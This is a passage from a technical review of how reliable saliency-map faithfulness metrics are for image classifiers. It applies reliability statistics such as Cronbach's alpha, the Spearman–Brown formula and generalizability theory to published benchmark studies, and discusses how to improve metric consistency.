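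That would be hard to obtain, though, because both scores include the output for the intact image, which varies between images and raises the raw correlation. If the paper instead oriented every score so that higher is better, a negative correlation would mean the same conflict that appeared in 2020, and differences in fragility would naturally produce it. This reading seems more likely, but the paper does not confirm it.

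Whether the two scores conflict matters for the advice to save computing time by using only one of them. Each score predicts the other, but if they conflict, the choice of score determines which images appear to have good maps.

### Changing the substitute pixels

Different versions of one metric agreed much better. On ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues compared their three substitutes and found correlations of 0.54 to 0.92:

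| Metric | Mean and blur | Mean and random | Blur and random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, MoRF | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Deletion, LeRF | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, MoRF | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Insertion, LeRF | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Segment deletion, MoRF | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Segment deletion, LeRF | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Two metrics that count removals or insertions until the predicted class changes had values between 0.60 and 0.83. For MoRF deletion, the value of 0.85 between mean and random replacement is higher than any of the 2020 values, perhaps because the random replacements in this study were closer to the mean. Insertion, which starts from an image made up entirely of the substitute, had the lowest values. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that the versions mostly provide the same information and recommend using one substitute instead of computing every version.

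In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) used the deletion metric to score more than 15 saliency methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, varying only what replaced the deleted pixels (the "baseline"). The baselines included added noise, constant values, local averages, shuffled pixels and filters that keep only some of the image's frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much that a researcher could pick a baseline to make a favoured method look good.

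They also prove that the problem does not depend on deep networks. In a linear model, the output is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so replacing pixel $i$ with zero lowers the output by $w_i x_i$, its weight times its value. Gradient × input computes this same quantity, so it is optimal under deletion, along with three other methods that give the same order in a linear model. If the metric adds random noise to the pixel instead, the expected change depends only on the weight, and methods based on the gradient alone become optimal.

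A two-pixel linear model shows how the best-scoring saliency method can depend on how a metric removes pixels. Pixel A has a weight of 1 and a value of 5, and pixel B has a weight of 3 and a value of 1. Setting a pixel to zero lowers the output by 5 for A and 3 for B, so A should rank first. Darkening a pixel by one unit lowers the output by 1 for A and 3 for B, so B should rank first. Gradient × input gives the correct order for zeroing, and the gradient gives it for darkening. The results differ because the two tests define removal differently, not because of measurement error.

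Picard and colleagues found that insertion gave a much more stable ranking across 11 substitutes, but they do not count this in its favour. They measured how unusual each partly altered image was for the network by its distance from the nearest normal image in the network's internal representation. For insertion, 80% of the score came from images far from any normal image, whereas for deletion, 80% came from images that were still fairly ordinary. They argue that the methods that score best under insertion are those that bring the image back to normal in the fewest steps, more or less regardless of the substitute.

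Choosing a better existing substitute did not solve the problem. Substitutes that removed more information also made the images unusual faster, and for most of them the network still confidently predicted some class when the substitute filled the entire image.

### Agreement about images and agreement about methods

Insertion is the most stable metric in one of these studies and the least stable in the other, but the results are compatible. Gevaert and colleagues correlated scores across images for a single saliency method, while Picard and colleagues compared the methods' average scores. Two metrics can rank the methods in the same order but differ on individual maps, as MoRF and F did in the earlier table of invented data.

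This distinction also helps in interpreting the most favourable result so far. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 13 explanation methods on four models that classify documents, label the entries in forms and receipts, or answer questions about a page. It ranked the methods under each metric for every combination of model and dataset and correlated the rankings. AOPC, faithfulness correlation, the area between the MoRF and LeRF curves, and a close relative of F all correlated strongly with one another. Sensitivity-n correlated with the others at about 0.5 to 0.65.

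In 2020, by contrast, correlations between F and MoRF ranged from 0.00 to 0.34. Averaging over many documents removes much of the random error in single scores, and the 13 methods ranged from very good to very poor, which makes it easier for metrics to rank them in the same order. The metrics in this study also used the same substitutes and the same groups of features, such as whole words and image patches, so there were fewer ways for their results to differ. These results do not show that AOPC and F would agree about the explanation of a single document.

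Monotonicity and Infidelity had no correlation with the other metrics. Saifullah and colleagues traced this to how little the two scores varied. Monotonicity can only be 0 or 1 and was nearly always 0, and Infidelity was almost the same for nearly every method. A score that hardly varies cannot correlate with anything, so the lack of agreement here is not evidence of which property either metric was meant to capture.

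How scores are grouped can change the measured agreement between metrics, even within a single study. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) used tabular data instead of images and tested explanations by rebuilding the model's predictions from them. Their metric's correlation with Infidelity was 0.12 across all datasets and models, but 0.43 when they ranked the four explanation methods separately within each combination of dataset, model and data split and averaged the 1,040 correlations. Its correlation with the faithfulness correlation metric fell from 0.63 to 0.45. Lower Infidelity scores are better, and Selbæk and Hammer do not state that they reversed the scores for this comparison, although their interpretation assumes that positive correlations mean agreement.

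Users always choose a method for a particular model and dataset, so the agreement figure within each model-dataset combination is the relevant one. The pooled figure also reflects differences between datasets that are unrelated to the explanations, such as the scale of the model's output.

### Noisy metrics or different properties?

The size of a weak correlation cannot show whether the metrics are noisy or measure different properties, because random error pulls correlations towards zero. If the errors of metrics $X$ and $Y$ are independent of each other and of the true scores,

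$$\mathrm{corr}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}(T_X,T_Y)\times\sqrt{\text{reliability}_X\times\text{reliability}_Y}$$

Psychologists call this attenuation. It extends the earlier limit on how well a single unreliable score can correlate with real faithfulness by allowing for error in both metrics.

For sensitivity analysis, for example, F and MoRF correlate at 0.34. The two versions of MoRF correlate at 0.62 for this method, which is a rough estimate of MoRF's reliability. Nobody has estimated the reliability of F. If it is 0.20, the highest correlation the two metrics could reach is √(0.62 × 0.20), or 0.35, so their true scores agree almost perfectly. If it is 0.90, the limit is 0.75, and the true scores correlate at only about 0.45.

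Both values for F are possible. Estimating it from 100 pixels adds an error of about 0.1 to each score. With that error, reliability is about 0.2 if the scores of different images have a standard deviation of 0.11, and about 0.9 if it is 0.32. Tomsett and colleagues plot the score distributions but don't give their standard deviations.

Attenuation cannot explain all of the disagreement. Independent errors can shrink a correlation but cannot change its sign, so they cannot turn agreement into the strong disagreement between MoRF and LeRF on SHAP's maps. That requires an influence shared by both metrics, such as fragility, and the attenuation formula is valid only without one. Independent errors could reduce a substantial correlation to 0.00, the value for F and MoRF on SHAP, only if at least one of the metrics were almost pure noise for those maps. With 10,000 images, chance would move that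 correlation by only about 0.01.

The study of concepts first measured the reliability of its faithfulness measures and found values of at least 0.90, so measurement error alone would still have allowed correlations of 0.90 or more. The average tau of 0.5 corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.7 if scores are roughly normal. Most of the shortfall must come from real differences between the measures, although they evidently also have much in common.

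Selbæk and Hammer found a similar case when they tested metrics on explanations they had deliberately damaged. Infidelity rated the intact explanation above one with heavy added noise 96% of the time, but above one with shuffled effects, where each effect was assigned to the wrong feature value, only 35% of the time. Random error alone would put the second figure near 50%, so the metric was systematically favoring the shuffled explanation. They attribute this to Infidelity responding largely to the size of the effects, which shuffling leaves unchanged.

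Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that differences in definition are the main reason metrics disagree. In their account, the general idea of faithfulness, that an explanation should describe the model's behaviour accurately, is incomplete. A metric has to add which altered inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the comparisons. They rewrite eight existing metrics in these terms and find three kinds of claim that an explanation might be making:

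- The relevances match the changes in output. F belongs here.
- Disturbing the features rated important changes the output, as MoRF requires.
- The important features are enough by themselves, or disturbing the others does no harm, which is close to what LeRF tests.

The three metrics of the 2020 study therefore test three different claims, and two of these can conflict. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a car a probability of 0.9. Either wheel alone adds 0.6 to a starting level of 0.1, the second wheel adds nothing more, and the number plate adds 0.2. An explanation that names only the left wheel scores well when the test is whether the named part is enough by itself, because keeping just that wheel gives 0.7, while keeping just the number plate gives 0.3. But removing the left wheel changes nothing, while removing the number plate lowers the probability by 0.2. The two criteria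 therefore rank the wheel and the number plate in opposite orders, even though neither is in error.

Shanklin and colleagues infer that better measurement will not make such metrics converge, and that the user has to decide which claim matters. They leave open whether the choice of substitute is part of the definition or a source of error. In the linear model, each substitute has its own correct order of pixels, which suggests that the choice can be part of the definition.

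Their argument shows that perfect metrics could disagree, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement in a given experiment comes from definitions. Working that out for single saliency maps would require the reliability of each metric, which Campbell and Fiske put on the diagonal of their table. The 2020 study allows only a rough estimate of reliability for MoRF and no comparable estimate for LeRF or F.

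## What averaging over images and repeating the measurement can fix

Benchmarks compare saliency methods by their average scores over many images, and these averages can be very consistent even when the rankings on individual images are not. Tomsett and colleagues conclude from the low alphas that overall scores are an unreliable guide to how faithful the methods will be on future images, and that rankings of methods based on such metrics "can be untrustworthy". Alpha alone cannot support this conclusion, because it describes the ranking from a single image.

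### The Spearman–Brown formula

Suppose that each image's ranking of the methods combines a part common to all images with an error that is independent from image to image. Averaging over $N$ images leaves the common part unchanged and divides the error variance by $N$. If $r$ is the reliability of one image's ranking, the reliability of the average is

$$R_N=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2/N}=\frac{Nr}{1+(N-1)r}$$

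Charles Spearman and William Brown published this formula independently in 1910. Psychologists use it to predict how much more reliable a test will become if they add similar questions. Alpha can replace $r$ here because, with many images, it nearly equals the average correlation between two images' rankings.

For MoRF with random colours, alpha was 0.13 after 100 replacements. Averaging the ranks over 100 images gives a reliability of 13 / (1 + 99 × 0.13) = 13 / 13.87, or 0.94. For F with mean replacement, alpha was only 0.04, but the same calculation gives 0.81 for 100 images and 0.998 for all 10,000.

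| Metric (four real methods) | One image | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, dataset mean | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| MoRF, random colours | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| MoRF, dataset mean | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |

A value of 0.94 means that if two researchers each drew 100 images of the same kind and averaged the ranks, their results would correlate at about 0.94. Researchers can therefore also use the formula to estimate how many images a benchmark needs.

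Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested this kind of prediction on human ratings. They twice collected 13 ratings of similarity in meaning for each of 353 word pairs. Krippendorff's alpha between the two collections was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. The formula predicts 0.946 for the averages. They argue that researchers who use averaged ratings should not report the agreement between individual raters as the reliability of their data, and they recommend publishing both figures. They leave open whether the usual cut-offs for single ratings should apply to averages.

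Averaging can reverse which of two sources is more reliable. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.559 for one expert's coherence ratings and 0.493 for one crowd worker's. But the study had three experts and five crowd workers, and the reliability was 0.792 for the experts' average and 0.829 for the crowd workers' average. Similarly, a metric with a low alpha can give a more reliable overall ranking than one with a higher alpha if it is averaged over enough additional images.

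### The averages in the 2020 study

This account fits the 2020 results of Tomsett and colleagues, who note that AOPC varied widely between images but its averages had very tight confidence intervals. AOPC scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation can hardly exceed 0.5. With 10,000 images, the standard error of the average is at most about 0.005.

These intervals also cover the average *scores* that benchmarks usually publish, whereas the Spearman–Brown calculation above is for average *ranks*. Average scores and average ranks can disagree. If one method scores 0.01 higher than another on 90 images and 0.20 lower on the other 10, it has the better average rank but the worse average score.

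A ranking can be highly reliable as a whole even when some pairs of methods are indistinguishable. Under MoRF with mean replacement, the formula gives the average ranks a reliability above 0.999, yet deep Taylor decomposition and sensitivity analysis had indistinguishable average scores. Their near-tie hardly lowers the coefficient because both are far from the other methods.

Averaging also cannot separate methods that a metric scores almost identically. Saifullah and colleagues compared explanation methods for document models, averaging scores across tasks, datasets and models. The methods were still statistically indistinguishable on Infidelity and monotonicity, the two metrics whose scores hardly varied.

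### The verdict on one map

Averaging over 10,000 other images doesn't help someone judge a single map. With two methods, an alpha of 0.04 means that one of them scores better on 60 out of 100 images. In a random sample of 100 images, that method will score better on a majority about 97% of the time, so the benchmark will nearly always identify it correctly, but it still has only a 60% chance of scoring better on the next image.

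Gevaert and colleagues recommend publishing the percentage of images on which one method outperforms another, which statisticians call the common language effect size. They used it to compare DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT, which requires less computation. The two had very similar scores overall, but DeepSHAP did better on about 60% to 80% of the ImageNet images under most metrics.

With 256 images, a share of 60% is more than three standard errors from an even split, so even the lower end of that range is good evidence that DeepSHAP scores better on more than half of such images. But DeepLIFT, which needs a fraction of the computation, would still have scored at least as well on up to 40% of them. Whether the extra computation is worthwhile depends on the user rather than on statistical significance, because with enough images even a share of 51% becomes significant.

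Because the alphas were low, Gevaert and colleagues drew a more limited conclusion than Tomsett and colleagues did. They advise using a statistical test before making any claim about a whole dataset, and recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods on the same images and does not require normally distributed scores. In their tests, almost every method beat a map of random numbers under nearly every metric on the two datasets of small greyscale images. On larger colour images, the results depended more on the metric.

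A low alpha is therefore a reason to test whether a difference in averages is real, but no reason to assume that it isn't.

### Images unlike the sample

The Spearman–Brown formula treats the benchmark's images as a random sample of the images to which the conclusion will apply. CIFAR-10's test set has 6,000 images of animals and 4,000 of vehicles. Suppose method A scores better than method B on 70% of the animals and 30% of the vehicles. It then wins on 54% of the whole test set, with a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, so its lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the conclusion that A is better would be wrong for anyone who wants to explain a classifier's decisions about trucks, because A does not score better on most vehicles.

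More images from the same test set would only make the 54% more precise. This is a practical concern because Tomsett and colleagues found that class affected the scores of every metric, although they did not report whether it changed the ranking of the methods. Gevaert and colleagues did find that the ranking changed between datasets, with DeepLIFT beating DeepSHAP on most MNIST images. They conclude that users should measure the methods on their own data instead of relying on published benchmarks.

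### Errors that every image shares

Averaging removes only errors that differ from image to image. If a metric gives one kind of map an undeserved advantage on every image, the advantage remains in full.

If a metric favors the less faithful of two methods by more than the true difference between them, averaging over more images makes it more likely to rank them wrongly. Suppose method A's maps are slightly more faithful than method B's and should score 0.02 higher on average, but the metric adds 0.05 to every one of B's scores. B then leads by 0.03 on average. If the difference between the two scores on a single image has a standard deviation of 0.20, B scores higher on 56% of images. B has the higher average about 93% of the time over 100 images, and almost always over 10,000.

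The edge detection baseline did well under LeRF, which shows that this risk is realistic, and the large sample leaves little doubt that it would do well again on similar images. Tomsett and colleagues recommend that developers of a metric look for ways to "trick" it, and give this result as an example. The reversal between MoRF and LeRF is also a difference between precisely estimated averages. These findings are better reasons than alpha to distrust a benchmark's overall ranking, because a larger sample would not remove them.

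Reliability statistics may even count such a bias as part of the true score. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) simulated language models rating 120 short texts for politeness and appropriateness, with a built-in bias that made them score longer texts higher than human raters did. The bias increased the differences between texts, which the analysis treated as real, and the usual checks of reliability and agreement with humans did not reveal it. It appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with text length. The equivalent check for a saliency metric would test whether its scores rise with an irrelevant property of the map, such as similarity to an edge map.

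### Test-retest reliability

Repeating a measurement on the same image addresses a different kind of error. Tomsett and colleagues set test-retest reliability aside because their methods and network were deterministic, but randomness can enter in several places:

- The metric may use random replacements, as the 2020 study did with random colours.
- It may score only a sample of perturbations. The 2020 version of F used 100 random pixels, and Sensitivity-n uses 100 random sets of pixels.
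- The saliency method itself may be random. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, rely on randomly altered copies of the image.

Scoring a saved saliency map twice measures only the randomness of the metric, while generating the map again before scoring it adds the randomness of the explanation method. DFKI's catalogue lists many studies that ran an explanation method repeatedly and measured how much its explanations changed, but those studies don't measure how much a metric's score changes for a fixed map.

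The 2020 study's version of F used the same 100 pixel positions for every image, so running it again with those positions and mean replacement would give identical scores and miss any error caused by the choice of positions. A useful retest would draw new positions. Sharing positions also limits what averaging over images can fix, because if they happened to miss the centre, where the object often is, they would miss it in every image.

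When Li and colleagues retested the measures in their study of concepts, only one fell below the required 0.90. It uses a language model to describe a concept from a few examples, uses a language model to predict from the description where the concept will be active, and scores the predictions. Li and colleagues suggest that it fell short because the language model samples words at random. The other measures were deterministic and passed.

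Passing a retest means little for a deterministic measure. MoRF with mean replacement would have a test-retest reliability of 1 for any deterministic saliency method, even though its alpha is 0.37. A retest is informative only if it varies something the user considers arbitrary.

### Sensitivity-n, repeated 100 times

Gevaert and colleagues ran such a retest on Sensitivity-n and their own variant, Seg-Sensitivity-n. Both metrics score a map by a correlation over random removals. Sensitivity-n removes pixels, while Seg-Sensitivity-n removes whole segments. They ran each metric 100 times on the same 256 images from each dataset and calculated two statistics.

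One measure was a signal-to-noise ratio for each image, $\mu^2/\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ is the average of the 100 scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. The segmented version had a higher ratio on all datasets, and the difference was largest on the three with 224 × 224 images.

They had expected this because a large image has far more possible sets of pixels than sets of segments, so 100 random sets represent the possibilities less well. This is unlikely to be the whole reason, because the sampling error of a correlation depends mainly on the number of sets drawn and the strength of the correlation, not on how many sets exist. With 100 sets and a true correlation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.10 and the signal-to-noise ratio is about 1. With a true correlation of 0.6, the standard error falls to about 0.06 and the ratio rises to 87. Much of the segmented version's advantage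 may therefore come from stronger correlations, perhaps because the map better predicts how the output changes when a whole segment is removed.

Another weakness of the signal-to-noise ratio as a measure of reliability is that it doesn't show whether a metric can distinguish one map from another. A metric that returned 0.60, give or take 0.01, for every map would still have an excellent ratio.

The other statistic, the noise fraction of variance, avoids this problem. It divides the variance between repeated scores of the same image by the total variance of all scores. One minus this fraction is the classical test-retest reliability for distinguishing between images. The noise fraction was much larger for the original Sensitivity-n than for the segmented version, again especially on large images.

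Users can reduce one source of error in Sensitivity-n without a new metric. Drawing 10,000 sets instead of 100 would cut the variance of the sampling error by a factor of 100, but it would require 10,000 runs of the classifier for each image. The experiment does not show how much this would raise alpha, because real differences in how well a method suits different images would remain even without noise in the scores.

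### Splitting the variance with generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, introduced earlier for its distinction between objects of measurement and facets, can handle images and repeats together. Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed it in the 1960s because classical test theory puts every source of error into a single term. For saliency scores, the simplest version splits each score into five parts:

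$$\text{score}=\text{overall mean}+\text{method}+\text{image}+(\text{method}\times\text{image})+\text{error}$$

The method part is how much better or worse a method scores on average. The image part raises or lowers the scores of all methods equally. The interaction, method × image, is how much a particular image suits a particular method. The error is the part of the score that changes when one scores the same map again, for example with new random colours. Each part except the overall mean has a variance: $\sigma_M^2$, $\sigma_I^2$, $\sigma_{MI}^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$.

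The analysis has two stages. A generalizability study (G-study) estimates the variances from data with repeated scores. A decision study (D-study) then uses them to predict the reliability of other designs. With $n_I$ images and $n_R$ runs per map, the coefficient for ranking the methods in general is

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\dfrac{\sigma_{MI}^2}{n_I}+\dfrac{\sigma_E^2}{n_I\,n_R}}$$

The formula leaves out the image variance because a shift that affects all methods equally cannot change their order. Using more images reduces both error terms, while using more runs reduces only the last term. With one run per map, the formula is the same as Spearman–Brown.

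For choosing the best map of one particular image, the interaction belongs to the signal, as in the earlier example of finding the best writer on one essay prompt:

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MI}^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MI}^2+\sigma_E^2/n_R}$$

### An invented example

The following scores are invented AOPC values, multiplied by 100. A metric with random replacement colours scores the maps of two methods on four images. It scores each map twice, with new colours each time.

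| Image | Method A, run 1 | Method A, run 2 | Method B, run 1 | Method B, run 2 | A's average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 56 | 56 | 60 | −4 |
| 2 | 50 | 46 | 38 | 42 | 8 |
| 3 | 62 | 58 | 50 | 54 | 8 |
| 4 | 44 | 48 | 40 | 44 | 4 |

The variances follow in four steps, each of which subtracts what the earlier sources contribute:

1. The two runs of every map differ by 4 points, which is a variance of 8. This is $\sigma_E^2$.
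2. A's lead has a variance of 32 across the images. It is a difference between two maps' scores, each averaged over two runs, so 32 = 2 × ($\sigma_{MI}^2$ + 8/2), and $\sigma_{MI}^2$ is 12.
3. The methods' averages are 52 and 48, which have a variance of 8. The interaction contributes 12/4 = 3 to this and the runs contribute 8/8 = 1, which leaves 4 for $\sigma_M^2$.
4. The images' averages are 56, 44, 56 and 44, which have a variance of 48. Subtracting 12/2 = 6 and 8/4 = 2 leaves 40 for $\sigma_I^2$.

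A decision study can now compare designs:

| Images | Runs per map | Which method is better in general? | Which map of one image is better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.67 |

Repeating the measurement hardly helps in choosing a method, because even with unlimited runs the coefficient for one image cannot exceed 4 / (4 + 12), or 0.25. It helps a great deal in comparing two maps of the same image, where adding more images does not help. A study with the first design would report a reliability of only 0.17 and could not show whether more images or more runs were needed. The 2020 study has only one run per map, so it cannot separate $\sigma_{MI}^2$ from $\sigma_E^2$.

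The same variances also predict a correlation across images of (40 + 12) / (40 + 12 + 8), or 0.87, between one method's scores in two runs. A researcher who checked only this figure might think the metric was reliable.

The 0.995 for single maps means that the verdict would come out the same with new colours, but the verdict could still be wrong. If random colours create misleading shapes on a certain kind of background, the effect may persist through every run, and the analysis will count it as a real difference between maps.

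### What more images cannot replace

Other arbitrary choices can be treated as further facets. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) did this for 22 benchmarks of AI agents, where a score depends on the language model, the tasks and the scaffold (the software that lets the model use tools). The benchmarks ranked fixed combinations of model and scaffold with reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994, but ranked the models themselves, regardless of scaffold, with reliabilities of only 0.148 to 0.841. An infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliabilities for models by at most 0.097, because the number of scaffolds would still have been small.

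Hardy and colleagues prove this in general: increasing one facet shrinks only the error terms that involve it. In a saliency benchmark, the images correspond to the tasks and the substitute for removed pixels could correspond to the scaffold. With endless images and $n_S$ substitutes, the coefficient for ranking the methods approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2+\sigma_{MS}^2/n_S}$$

where $\sigma_{MS}^2$ is the variance from substitutes that suit some methods better than others. A study with one substitute can't detect this variance and counts it as part of the difference between methods. Suppose that 2 of the 4 points of method variance in the example came from how well each method's maps suited random colours. The reliability for a conclusion about substitutes in general could then never exceed 2 / (2 + 2), or 0.50, however many images the benchmark had. Averaging over four substitutes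 would raise the limit to 0.80.

In the 2020 results, the best method under MoRF was gradient × input with mean replacement but SHAP with random colours, which suggests that this variance is not zero. The variance counts as error if the claim is meant to generalise to other substitutes, but a researcher with a good reason to use one particular substitute can treat that choice as fixed.

Repeating a measurement under one fixed setup can overstate its reliability, as the simulated ratings in Kishore show. Repeated runs of one language model with one prompt agreed closely, with alphas of 0.91 to 0.94. But when other models and prompt wordings were treated as equally acceptable, the reliability of a single rating was 0.74. Using five runs instead of one raised it only to 0.78, while using four ratings spread over two models and two prompts raised it to 0.88. Repeated runs were the least effective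 use of computing time because run-to-run variation was a small part of the error. They might be among the most effective for a metric as noisy as Sensitivity-n on large images.

### No such study of saliency metrics yet

There seems to be no published generalizability study of saliency metrics. The closest work in interpretability, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), studies automatically written descriptions of the features inside a network. It splits the variance in their scores among the feature, the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description and the architecture. Its statistical model has no interaction terms, so it cannot show whether changing one of the other factors reorders the features, the kind of variance that matters most for a ranking.

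The data for a saliency study would be fairly easy to collect. Gevaert and colleagues had 14 methods and 256 images per dataset, and would only have needed to repeat every random metric a few times for every method. The number of methods would limit how precisely the study could estimate $\sigma_M^2$, the variance between methods. In Kishore, the estimated variance between three language models was 0.077, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six language models on four safety benchmarks and estimated a generalizability coefficient of 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879. With four saliency methods, the estimate of $\sigma_M^2$ would probably be similarly imprecise, even with 10,000 images. The interaction and the run-to-run error would be much easier to estimate, because every image provides new information about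 them.

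## Attempts to raise reliability, and why a high value can mislead

Averaging over many images can make a benchmark's overall ranking reliable, but the rankings from individual images still disagree as much as before. Reducing that disagreement requires changing the network or the metric. Researchers have tried both, and some of the resulting alphas are far higher than any in the 2020 study.

### Training the network on perturbed images

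Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, suspected that comparisons of saliency methods give inconsistent results from image to image because perturbed images are unlike the training images, which makes the network's output erratic. They changed how the network is trained, left the metrics unchanged, and used alpha to compare the training procedures.

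One change was to add perturbed images to the training data. These imitate the metrics' own alterations, such as blacking out the most relevant regions or blurring everything else. A rough saliency map, the average of the network's last feature maps, determines which regions to alter. Another was to add adversarial images, in which every pixel changes by at most 1/255 of its range, in whatever way most misleads the network. Training on the adversarial images should make the network's output vary more smoothly as an image changes.

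The last change was to replace the usual training loss, $-\log p$, with the focal loss:

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Here $p$ is the network's probability for the correct class. With $\gamma=2$, an image at $p=0.9$ contributes only a hundredth of its usual loss, while one at $p=0.5$ contributes a quarter. Raising a probability from 0.9 to 0.999 therefore reduces the loss very little. This might help because very high confidence, like that of the 2020 network, can make the saliency methods hard to tell apart.

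Gomez and Mouchère trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer CNN, on five datasets: birds, cars, aircraft, endoscopic images of the bowel, and time-lapse images of human embryos. On 100 to 200 images from each, they scored 12 saliency methods (four CAM-based, four gradient-based and four perturbation-based) with eight metrics. These included deletion, insertion and four metrics related to F, which correlate relevance with changes in the output.

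The other two metrics were average drop and average drop in deletion. Average drop multiplies the image by its saliency map, which darkens the unimportant regions, and records how far the classifier's confidence falls, with a small fall being good. Average drop in deletion inverts the map first, which darkens the important regions instead, so a large fall is good.

### What the training changed

The table shows the average change in alpha over all datasets and metrics, and the accuracy on normal bird photographs. Its fourth column gives the "minimum benchmark size", explained below.

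| Added to training | Alpha, all 12 methods | Alpha, perturbation-based methods | Minimum benchmark size, perturbation-based methods | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 70% | 76.6% |
| Perturbed images | +0.06 | +0.09 | 83% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial images | −0.01 | −0.01 | 56% | 72.7% |
| Focal loss | +0.03 | +0.02 | 67% | 79.0% |
| Perturbed images, focal loss | +0.07 | +0.11 | 76% | 73.9% |
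| Adversarial images, focal loss | −0.01 | −0.01 | 55% | 72.0% |
| Perturbed and adversarial images | +0.05 | +0.05 | 73% | 71.3% |
| All three | +0.08 | +0.06 | 64% | 70.0% |

Averaging hides large changes in both directions. On the car photographs, combining perturbed images with focal loss raised alpha from 0.07 to 0.36 for the "average drop in deletion" metric, but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.50 for the "average drop" metric.

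The results give the hypothesis some support. Every setting with perturbed images raised alpha over the 12 methods, but adversarial images alone did not. Adversarial training also lowered the networks' accuracy on perturbed images (from 44% to 37% for birds), while training on perturbed images raised the bird figure to 57%. Gomez and Mouchère then varied the weight of the perturbed images in training on the car dataset. For deletion, alpha rose steadily with the weight. For insertion, a tenth of the full weight produced most of the gain, perhaps because blurred images are easier to learn than images with black patches.

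But accuracy on perturbed images cannot be the whole explanation. Combining all three changes gave the highest average alpha, yet accuracy on perturbed bird images was 47%, barely above the ordinary network's.

*AttributionLab* (2023) tested faithfulness metrics in a controlled setting where the relevant pixels are known by design. When the network had never seen the substitute values in training, insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-n did not reliably rank methods by how well they found those pixels. Unfamiliar perturbations can therefore reduce a metric's validity as well as its reliability.

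But making all three changes lowered accuracy on normal images on every dataset, by between 1.8 percentage points for cars and 6.6 for birds. Each training step also processes four batches of images instead of one. Using perturbed images with focal loss lowered accuracy less, by at most 2.7 points, and accuracy on the embryo images rose slightly.

### How many images a benchmark needs

If images agree more on how methods rank, a benchmark should need fewer of them. Gomez and Mouchère counted how often each method ranked first and took the most frequent winner as the best. Their minimum benchmark size is the smallest share of the images that would still give the same winner with at least 95% probability. They calculated this probability from each method's share of first places in the full set.

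Training with perturbed images and focal loss lowered the average minimum for CAM-based methods from 47% of the images to 29%. For every group of methods, at least one training procedure lowered it. But the best procedure differed between groups, and with seven procedures to choose from, one could easily beat the ordinary network by chance.

Training procedures that raised alpha more tended to require a larger minimum benchmark size. Across the eight procedures, Spearman's rho between the average change in alpha and the minimum size is 0.81 for perturbation-based methods, 0.83 for gradient-based ones and 0.74 for CAM-based ones. For perturbation-based methods, perturbed images with focal loss produced the largest rise in alpha but increased the share of images needed from 70% to 76%, while adversarial images with focal loss slightly lowered alpha and reduced the share to 55%.

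This is possible because alpha covers the whole ranking, while the minimum size depends only on which method comes first. Suppose method A comes first and B second on 51% of images, they swap places on the rest, and C is always third and D last. Alpha is 0.90, but a benchmark needs nearly 7,000 images to identify A as the winner with 95% probability. Now suppose A comes first on 60% of images and the ranking is otherwise random. Alpha is only 0.13, yet 20 images are nearly always enough to identify A. Someone who wants only the best method should therefore look at how often each method comes first.

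### Significance tests on 5,000 resamples

Gomez and Mouchère tested whether each change in alpha was statistically significant. They drew 5,000 bootstrap samples of the images for each network, calculated alpha for each sample, and compared the two sets of values with a t-test or a similar test.

This procedure makes almost any difference significant, because the test treats the 5,000 values as separate observations even though they all come from the same 100 to 200 images. If alpha has a standard error of 0.03, a difference of little more than 0.001 would be significant in a t-test on 5,000 resamples, and drawing more resamples would make even smaller differences significant. Between two independent sets of images, the difference would have to be about 0.08 to be significant.

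The two changes on the car photographs, 0.29 and 0.11, are large enough to pass this stricter test, but many smaller changes may not be. A better procedure would resample the same images for both networks and check whether the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

Even that would account only for the choice of images. The comparison seems to use one trained network per procedure and dataset, and retraining from a different random start might give a different alpha.

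### Is it still the same network?

People use saliency maps to understand a particular network. If the maps' faithfulness can be measured only on a version retrained to handle black patches, the measurement may not apply to the version in use. *EvalAttAI* (2023) raises this objection to all metrics that rely on retraining.

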